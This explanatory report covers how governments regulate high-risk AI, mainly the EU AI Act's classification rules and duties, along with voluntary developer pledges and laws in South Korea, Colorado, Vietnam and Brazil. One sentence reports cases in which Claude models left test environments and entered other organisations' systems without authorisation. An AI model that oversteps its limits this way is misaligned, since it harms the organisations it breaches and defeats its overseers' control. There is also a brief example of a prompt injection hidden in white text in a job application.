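# How governments regulate high-risk AI and use voluntary commitments by AI developers

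## What do governments mean by high-risk AI, and what is a voluntary commitment?

AI regulation is the set of laws, codes and agreements that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. Most of it takes one of two forms. Some governments pass laws that set special requirements for AI they consider high-risk. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. Governments also ask the companies that build the most capable AI to make public promises that the law doesn't require, known as voluntary commitments or pledges. Often both apply to the same company. For example, EU law may require a company to run certain tests, and the company may have promised the White House that it would run similar ones.

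### A risky use and a risky model

In EU law, whether AI is "high-risk" depends mostly on its intended use rather than on the technology itself. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, applies the label to uses that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, credit scoring that can lead to someone being denied a loan, and robot-assisted surgery, none of which needs an especially powerful model.

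The European Commission's *Employment* illustrates this with examples from hiring. Software that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a "top 5" is high-risk. Software that makes the same comparison to suggest CV improvements to a candidate is not high-risk, because the candidate runs it outside the employer's control and outside the selection process. The two programs could share most of their code. A tool that only schedules interviews is also not high-risk, since it plays no part in choosing candidates.

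Other dangers do not depend on the declared purpose. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software can help with a cyberattack whether its maker sells it as a coding assistant or as a tutor. EU law puts these dangers in a separate category, "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines that risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold changes as models improve.

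Laws and reports do not use these terms consistently. South Korea's law uses "high-impact" for AI systems in critical sectors, which is close to what the EU calls "high-risk". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It uses "systemic risks" for harms that arise when AI changes how people and institutions behave, such as disruption of the labour market.

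Risky uses and risky models call for different rules because different people have the information regulators need. A regulator looking at a hiring tool wants to know whether it unfairly scores women or disabled applicants lower, and whether a recruiter can overrule it. The employer has some of that information, so it needs duties as well as the developer. If a model can help attackers, usually only the developer can find out the worst it can do, whether its safeguards hold and who could steal it.

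Timing also matters, because a check before sale may be enough for a hiring tool, but a model can do damage before anyone sells it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases, reported by the AI company Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. A list of risky uses does not cover such incidents, because the models were only being tested. The AI Act's scope clause, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. Rules aimed at powerful models, on the other hand, would miss a simple scoring program that wrongly turns people down for loans. The EU has both kinds of rules partly because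 of these gaps.

### The companies and the models

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system in its work. If a software firm sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither, because the European Commission's text excludes personal, non-professional use.

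A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their own products. The same Claude model can draft a letter, fix a program and, inside another company's software, answer customers' complaints. In the legal sense, a model becomes part of an AI system only when a company adds other components, such as a chat window.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in 2023, but by 2026 it was well behind the most capable models.

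Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Some companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download. Others guard them closely, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully or fail. A red team might pose as a chemistry student and ask how to make a nerve agent, phrasing the request fifty different ways to see whether the model answers any of them.

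A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. Much of it usually consists of "if-then" commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds security measures, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. Some frameworks go further, such as Meta's, which in the version they summarise commits the company not to release a model it rates "high" risk and to stop developing one it rates "critical".

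### From binding law to a bare promise

Some arrangements between governments and AI companies are much more binding than others. The AI Act's bans are among the strictest. One of them has made social scoring illegal in the EU since 2 February 2025, whether or not a company agrees to it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are also law, but they do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products, according to a Council announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

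Some codes are voluntary to sign but carry legal effects. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The code covers transparency and copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. Under the EU's looser AI Pact, the Commission invites companies to comply voluntarily with the Act's key obligations, to ease the transition to the new rules.

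The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general, is only a promise. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Under the accord, developers of frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as a way of formalising industry self-regulation.

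A scheme can be voluntary on paper but very hard to refuse in practice. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework through which the US government reviews frontier models and gets priority access to them, but the administration kept the text confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asked the president that September to publish it. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't judge how voluntary the framework is in practice.

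### Who promises what to whom

A company makes the pledge, usually through its chief executive or another senior officer. The pledge is often made to a single government, as with the accord, but it can also be made to an international gathering. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries made commitments. An industry body, the AI Industry Alliance of China, coordinated pledges by 17 companies in December 2024.

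In a contract, each side gives something and can normally go to court if the other fails to deliver. A pledge alone generally doesn't give a government that right. Some deals look more like contracts, though. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government early versions of their models, which a unit of the Commerce Department would evaluate before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Each side has a definite job under that agreement, but a court wouldn't necessarily enforce it.

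A technical standard describes a method and is not a promise by the experts who write it. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI, and companies can choose whether to adopt it. Standards can still have legal effect. In the EU, once the Commission officially cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

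Pledges are easiest to confuse with a company's own policy, because the two often go together. The developers at Seoul promised governments that they would publish frontier safety frameworks, but each framework is the company's own document, with thresholds that the company chose and can revise. A developer can therefore weaken its framework and still keep its promise to have one.

The exact wording of a pledge also matters more than its headline. When the accord's signatories met White House officials in December 2026, they "committed to" having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee doesn't meet in time has arguably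 not broken its pledge.

The parties also don't always agree on what a pledge is for. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Three years later, Basu reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the new accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as all that was needed.

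### The main public bodies

- The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and helps to run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, evaluates models that developers agree to share, including those from Google, Microsoft and xAI.
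- The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its Hiroshima AI Process has a voluntary reporting framework, under which at least 20 developers have published accounts of how they manage risk.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, runs that reporting framework and maintains a set of AI principles from 2019.

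### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- July 2023: Seven companies make the first White House commitments. Eight more follow in September, and Apple joins in July 2024, as the administration announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs a wide-ranging order on AI, which appears in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
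- November 2023: The first global AI safety summit, in Britain, produces the Bletchley Declaration, with 28 signatories.
- May 2024: At the Seoul summit, 16 developers promise to publish frontier safety frameworks.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force. Its first bans apply from 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, by the timetable of the European Commission (2025).
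- February 2026: The New Delhi Declaration, from that year's summit, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk contrasts this with Bletchley's heavier focus on safety.
- 27 July 2026: The AI Omnibus enters into force three days after publication, a sequence that the law firm Cooley sets out in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postpones the EU's high-risk duties and adds a ban on AI "nudification" apps, effective that December.
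- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 3 December 2026: The signatories agree to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

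## How does the European Union decide that an AI system is high-risk, and what follows?

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act. Suppose a small software firm wants to sell a supermarket chain a program that reads job applications, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The firm must work out for itself whether the program is high-risk under Article 6. No authority classifies the program in advance, although the national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can later disagree with the firm's conclusion.

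The main aid for classifying a system is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it published the draft on 19 May. The Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software. The final version will not be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it, so a provider that departs from it would be wise to record its reasons.

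### What the provider intends

Article 6 applies only to programs that meet the Act's definition of an AI system. Roughly, the program must work with some autonomy and infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that learned to score job applicants from thousands of past hiring decisions meets this definition, but a spreadsheet that adds one point per year of experience probably doesn't.

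The firm then has to determine the program's intended purpose. The Act bases this on what the provider says in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation, so a disclaimer in the small print does not exempt the program. If the website shows a recruiter choosing from a ranked list, the European Commission would treat the program as high-risk even if the firm's terms of service forbid use in hiring.

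The same reasoning applies to general-purpose assistants. If a company presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose under the Commission's draft, particularly where they are feasible and easy to foresee. This broad reading would make many ordinary office assistants high-risk unless their makers clearly exclude high-risk uses in everything they publish.

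Customers can also become providers. If the supermarket chain buys a chatbot whose maker has excluded hiring and sets it up to rank applicants anyway, the chain has changed the chatbot's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies if it puts its own brand on the software firm's ranking program or substantially modifies it. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), obliges the original provider to help such a customer with documents and technical access. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one, which gives chatbot makers a second reason to exclude hiring.

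### The product-safety route

Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, which cover products including toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of one, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The classification depends heavily on what counts as a safety component, a definition the AI Omnibus narrowed. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, performance or non-safety quality control do not qualify. In a lift, for example, software that assigns cars to floors to shorten queues would normally not qualify, but software that detects a person caught in the doors would. Lawmakers also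 excluded products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, the requirements mostly apply later, through changes to the product laws. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the remaining Section A laws already protect people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the overlapping AI Act duties.

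None of this touches the applicant-ranking program, which is not part of any physical product.

### The eight areas of use

Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 6 and Annex III, which lists specific uses of AI in eight areas. A system must match one of those uses to be high-risk under Annex III, and being used in one of the areas is not enough.

| Area | One of the uses on the list |
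|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a database |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding who gets a place at a school or college |
| Employment | Analysing and filtering job applications, and evaluating candidates |
| Essential private and public services | Assessing whether a person is creditworthy |
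| Law enforcement | Evaluating how reliable a piece of evidence is |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials to examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to research and interpret facts and law |

Some distinctions in the list of high-risk uses are narrow. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* shows that the biometrics entry excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so a face scan that unlocks an office door is not high-risk. The list includes credit scoring and pricing for life and health insurance, but not financial fraud detection or car insurance.

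The Commission reviews the list every year and can add, amend or remove uses without reopening the whole Act, if it meets the conditions the Act sets for each kind of change.

The ranking program matches the employment entry almost word for word, but that doesn't settle whether it is high-risk, because Article 6 also contains an exemption.

### The exemption, and why profiling cancels it

A system with a use on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions applies. The recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give examples:

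- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicates among a large number of applications.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher graded some pupils unusually harshly would fit.
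- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files or translating documents.

The software firm might try the last of these, arguing that a recruiter makes the final choice and the score only helps prepare for it. This argument is weak because a recruiter with 400 applications will probably read the top of the list and little else. It also fails because scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling, and a system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their performance at work.

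So in hiring, the exemption mostly helps tools that handle the paperwork without assessing the person.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, show it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The AI Omnibus kept the registration requirement, but providers no longer have to publish a short summary of why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where they sell it. Outsiders can still see which exemption a provider has claimed, but they have lost the easiest way to judge whether the claim is sound. If an authority finds the claim wrong, it can order the provider to comply with the full rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

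### What the firm has to do before selling

Most of the Act's third chapter covers the provider's duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the chapter with the recent changes marked.

Risk management comes first and continues for as long as the system is in use. The firm must identify the harms its program could foreseeably cause, including through misuse, and reduce the risk of them. For example, the program might mark applicants down for career gaps, which would disadvantage mothers more than fathers, or recruiters might treat a score of 71 as clearly better than 69 when the difference is meaningless. The firm must also test the program against measures and thresholds it chose in advance, so that it can't pick a flattering test after seeing the results.

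The data rules apply to the examples used to train and test the program. These examples must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the purpose. If the firm trained its program on the records of a chain that rarely promoted older workers, the program may have learned to prefer younger ones. The firm must look for such biases and correct them.

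Checking for bias can require sensitive data. For example, a provider has to know which applicants are disabled to check whether they score lower. The Act therefore lets providers process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, on conditions that include trying other data first, not sharing the sensitive data with third parties and deleting it afterwards. The European Union extended this permission to deployers in 2026, so the supermarket chain could run its own check.

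The firm must then write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the program complies, and keep it for ten years. Small firms can use a simplified form. The program has to log events automatically, so that someone can later trace how it was working when it scored a particular applicant. The firm must also give the chain instructions that explain how accurate the program is, where it fails and how staff should supervise it.

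Human oversight is partly a design duty, because the firm has to build the program so that a recruiter can understand its limits, ignore or reverse a score, and stop the program. The Act mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A screen that hides every applicant below the top ten would be hard to defend, even if it had an "override" button.

The program must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. If a language model reads the applications, the firm has to guard against tricks such as an applicant using hidden white text on a white page to tell the model to award full marks.

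The firm must also have a quality management system, a set of written procedures covering design, testing, data, record-keeping and who is responsible for what. After the sale, it has to monitor how the program performs, fix faults and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as serious incidents, as can accidents that injure people.

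Very few of these requirements include numerical thresholds. The Act does not specify how many older applicants a data set must include to be "sufficiently representative", or what error rate is acceptable in a ranking. This flexibility lets one law cover both exam marking and border control, but it makes it hard for a small firm to know whether it complies. Technical standards should provide the missing detail.

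### From the conformity assessment to the market

Before selling the program, the firm has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. For seven of the eight areas, including employment, the provider does this itself. It verifies its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements and confirms that the program matches its documents. The provider of a biometric system must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work, unless it has fully applied the official standards.

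Products under Section A of Annex I go through the assessment that their own product law requires, which also covers the AI requirements. A notified body typically assesses a surgical robot, for example. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, and the AI Omnibus confirmed that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI. To use it, they must also apply standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

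Once the ranking program passes the assessment, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also used on toys and kettles, and registers itself and the program in the EU database. It can then sell the program throughout the EU. If the firm later makes a substantial change that it had not planned for in the assessment, it has to repeat the assessment.

The first independent check of the firm's work on the applicant-ranking program may therefore come only after the program has scored thousands of people. A regulator could then request the firm's documents and logs, but it would need a reason to do so, such as a complaint.

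### The employer's duties and the fines

As the deployer, the supermarket chain has its own duties. It has to follow the instructions, assign people with the training and authority to oversee the program, monitor how it runs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the chain chooses the input data, it has to make sure the data suits the program's purpose. If the program appears to be causing harm, the chain has to stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

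The chain must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it rejects an applicant based on the score, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the program's role. This addresses one of the European Commission's main reasons for the rules, that people often can't find out why an AI system reached a result and so can't tell whether they were treated unfairly. Employers that use such systems on existing staff must first tell the workers and their representatives.

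Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those using AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out who could be harmed and what they would do about it. Ordinary private employers are exempt, so a supermarket could use a program that ranks job applicants without an assessment, while a town council would need one for the same program.

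A company that breaches the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for banned practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A software firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000 for breaching the high-risk rules, while a supermarket chain with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. An order to take its only product off the market would probably harm the small firm far more than the fine.

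National authorities normally enforce these rules, but the EU AI Office alone supervises a hiring tool if the same company makes the tool and the general-purpose model it runs on. The AI Office can inspect premises, issue fines, and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to comply.

### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for high-risk systems already under product-safety and quality-management rules. Mills notes that other systems will cost more. The estimate therefore fits an established maker of medical devices much better than a software firm that has never had to certify anything.

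How much the Act would add to companies' costs was already in dispute when it was only a proposal. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost for a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. Most of the gap between that and the Commission's lower figures seems to come from the quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller says that setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that it would be "misleading" to count this cost, because most companies making AI already had such a system.

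That reply may hold for large manufacturers, but it hardly applies to a start-up selling recruitment software. The €31 billion total is harder to defend. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose researchers worked on the cost study Mueller used, objected that he had applied the costs to all AI investment, whereas the study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would bear them.

Lawmakers have since let small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies use a simplified quality management system. This should reduce the firm's costs to well below €400,000, but nobody will know how far below until companies have gone through the process.

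### Why the dates moved

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Parliament (2026) voted for the text on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. The Parliament's research service gives the adoption date as 29 May, which is before either vote. The Official Journal published the regulation, dated 8 July, on 24 July. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

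Late standards were a large part of the reason. Without harmonised standards, the software firm would have no officially recognised way to test its data for bias, for example. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management systems, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's research service.

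When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it also said that member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would assess systems, and that companies lacked guidance. It argued that applying the rules on schedule anyway would sharply increase costs and slow innovation. The final regulation also cites the risk that authorities in different countries would interpret the same vague duty differently.

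In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli thinks the debate has blamed standards too much. Companies don't have to use them and can show compliance in other ways, so the duties could legally have started without any standards in place. Enforcement could not have worked without national authorities, and that problem was the fault of governments. Her point weakens the claim that the delay was unavoidable, but without standards the software firm would still have had to invent its own tests and hope that a regulator accepted them.

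### Too little change, or too much

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus mainly postponed the problem. The standards are meant to cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, but she argues that a standard that works in one field is of little use in another. Notified bodies able to assess a product under several laws at once are also scarce. A provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing might still be waiting for it in December 2027, and she thinks the uncertainty favours companies that can afford lawyers.

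Her description of the changes as more cosmetic than real is largely right for the applicant-ranking program. The Omnibus reduced paperwork for small firms but left the list of high-risk uses and the substance of the duties almost unchanged. Her description fits products less well, because taking machinery out of the directly applicable rules and narrowing the meaning of "safety component" will change what some manufacturers have to do, and perhaps whether their systems are high-risk.

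The opposite camp objects to those changes, among other things. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in *The AI Omnibus* that the law should never have been reopened before its main safeguards had even begun to apply. It calls the reopening deregulation presented as simplification, and would have preferred the Commission to work on guidance, standards and enforcement. The European Union says in the regulation that it has simplified the rules without lowering the level of protection. That is plausible for the duties themselves, but harder to accept for the people whom high-risk systems will assess in the 16 months before the Annex III duties start.

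The gap could last much longer for some systems. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when those duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that postponing the start could leave some sensitive systems outside the rules permanently. The final text supports this warning, because one lawful sale before the deadline exempts every later copy of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

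If the software firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it could still sell the same program to new employers in 2031 without a conformity assessment. Anti-discrimination and data-protection laws would apply to the program, but the AI Act's high-risk duties would not. The firm would have a reason not to change the design, even if it found a way to make the rankings fairer.

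## How do other governments define high-risk AI?

Like the EU, most governments that regulate high-risk AI start with a list of uses. They differ over which uses they list, whether a system is exempt if a human makes the decision, and how much they require of companies. South Korea and Vietnam have such laws in force. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and Brazil has a bill. Japan, the United Kingdom and China have no general high-risk category, and the US federal government has one only for its own agencies.

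### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, defines a system as "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area and may significantly affect people's safety or basic rights. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, these areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear safety, transport, recruitment, loan assessments and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. The list also includes the assessment of school pupils, and the government can add areas by presidential decree, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

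The company reviews whether its system is high-impact before launch and can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the result. If the system is high-impact, the company must tell users in advance and take safety and reliability measures, including human supervision. It must also try to assess the system's effect on people's basic rights. There is no fine for skipping this assessment, but public bodies must give priority to products that have had one, which gives companies that want government customers a reason to do it.

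The highest fine is KRW 30 million, about US$20,000, whatever the size of the company. The ministry can impose it on a company that fails to tell users about high-impact AI, on a foreign company that fails to appoint a required local agent, or on one that ignores a corrective order. If a company neglects the safety measures, the ministry must first investigate and order a correction, and can fine the company only if it disobeys.

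Even those fines are mostly on hold, because the ministry is running a grace period of at least a year during which it will generally neither investigate nor fine anyone. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, the exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical commentary written before the Act took effect, quotes ministry documents promising an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That seems a fair description for 2026, since an ordinary breach can't lead to a fine before late January 2027.

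### Colorado's replaced law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive AI law in a US state, but it never took effect. It would have required companies that build or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by an automated system on grounds such as race, age or disability. It would also have required annual impact assessments. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes how the start date was delayed from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May of that year, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

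Colorado's new law drops the term "high-risk". It covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person in certain domains, including employment. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law removes the duty to prevent discrimination. The law also removes the annual assessments. The remaining requirements are mainly transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

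The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying the disclosure duties. Companies may therefore get the details very late.

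Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, also seen in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's delay of its own AI Act. A bipartisan legislative committee recommended the new approach.

### Vietnam's list of 46 systems

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the English translation on the government's news portal, VGP, defines a high-risk system as one that can cause significant harm to life, health, people's lawful rights, the public interest or national security. A medium-risk system is one that could mislead people because they don't realise they are dealing with AI or looking at something it made. All other systems are low-risk.

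Vietnam's definition of high-risk AI could cover many systems, but the list that puts it into practice is much narrower. An April 2026 decree bases high-risk status on a list issued by the prime minister, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). The government issued the list on 30 June, and it took effect on 15 August. It has 46 entries, as published in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Of these, 31 are in transport, mostly aviation, and the other 15 are in ethnic affairs and religion, education, healthcare, banking and judicial proceedings.

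Many entries on Vietnam's list apply only where the system acts without human approval. A bank's lending system, for example, is high-risk only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the loan reaches a size that the State Bank sets. In the EU, a system that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk even if a bank employee makes the decision. A Vietnamese bank could probably avoid the high-risk duties by having an employee approve each loan, though this will depend largely on how closely inspectors check whether that approval is "independent".

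The provider classifies its own system and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting a medium- or high-risk system into use. A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment. An outside body must do the assessment for six of the 46 entries, including robots that treat patients without a professional confirming each adjustment and systems that cut off benefits on suspicion of fraud without an independent check first. The provider can do the assessment itself for the other 40. The continuing duties look much like the EU's and cover risk management, data quality, records and human oversight, but the law exempts companies from handing over source code when they account for their systems.

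Vietnam is stricter than the EU in two respects. First, systems already in use when the list took effect must comply by 1 March 2027, or by 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The EU, by contrast, exempts most existing systems until their design changes significantly. Second, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim, with exceptions such as events beyond anyone's control. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer.

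Vietnam's AI law leaves the size of fines to the government. An earlier draft proposed up to 2% of revenue in severe cases, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*, but the National Assembly passed the law without a figure. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's Draft AI Law* explains that fines in Vietnam can't be enforced without a separate decree. The government has issued one for the digital technology industry, with fines of up to VND 200 million (under US$8,000) for organisations. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu’à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026) doesn't mention breaches of the AI law's high-risk duties. It says the decree takes effect on 22 November 2026, while Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) gives 22 December.

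### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text is the closest of the four to the EU's AI Act. It requires an algorithmic impact assessment for the uses it lists as high-risk, which include recruiting and screening job applicants. People affected by a high-risk system would have a right to an explanation, to challenge the result and to ask for human review. Fines could reach R$50 million per breach or 2% of the corporate group's revenue in Brazil. Before the vote, senators took social media recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list.

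The bill differs from the EU's AI Act mainly in who would apply it. The existing regulators of sectors such as banking, health and telecommunications would stay responsible for AI in their sectors, and the data protection authority would coordinate them. The regulators could also add to the list of high-risk uses.

### Governments without a general category

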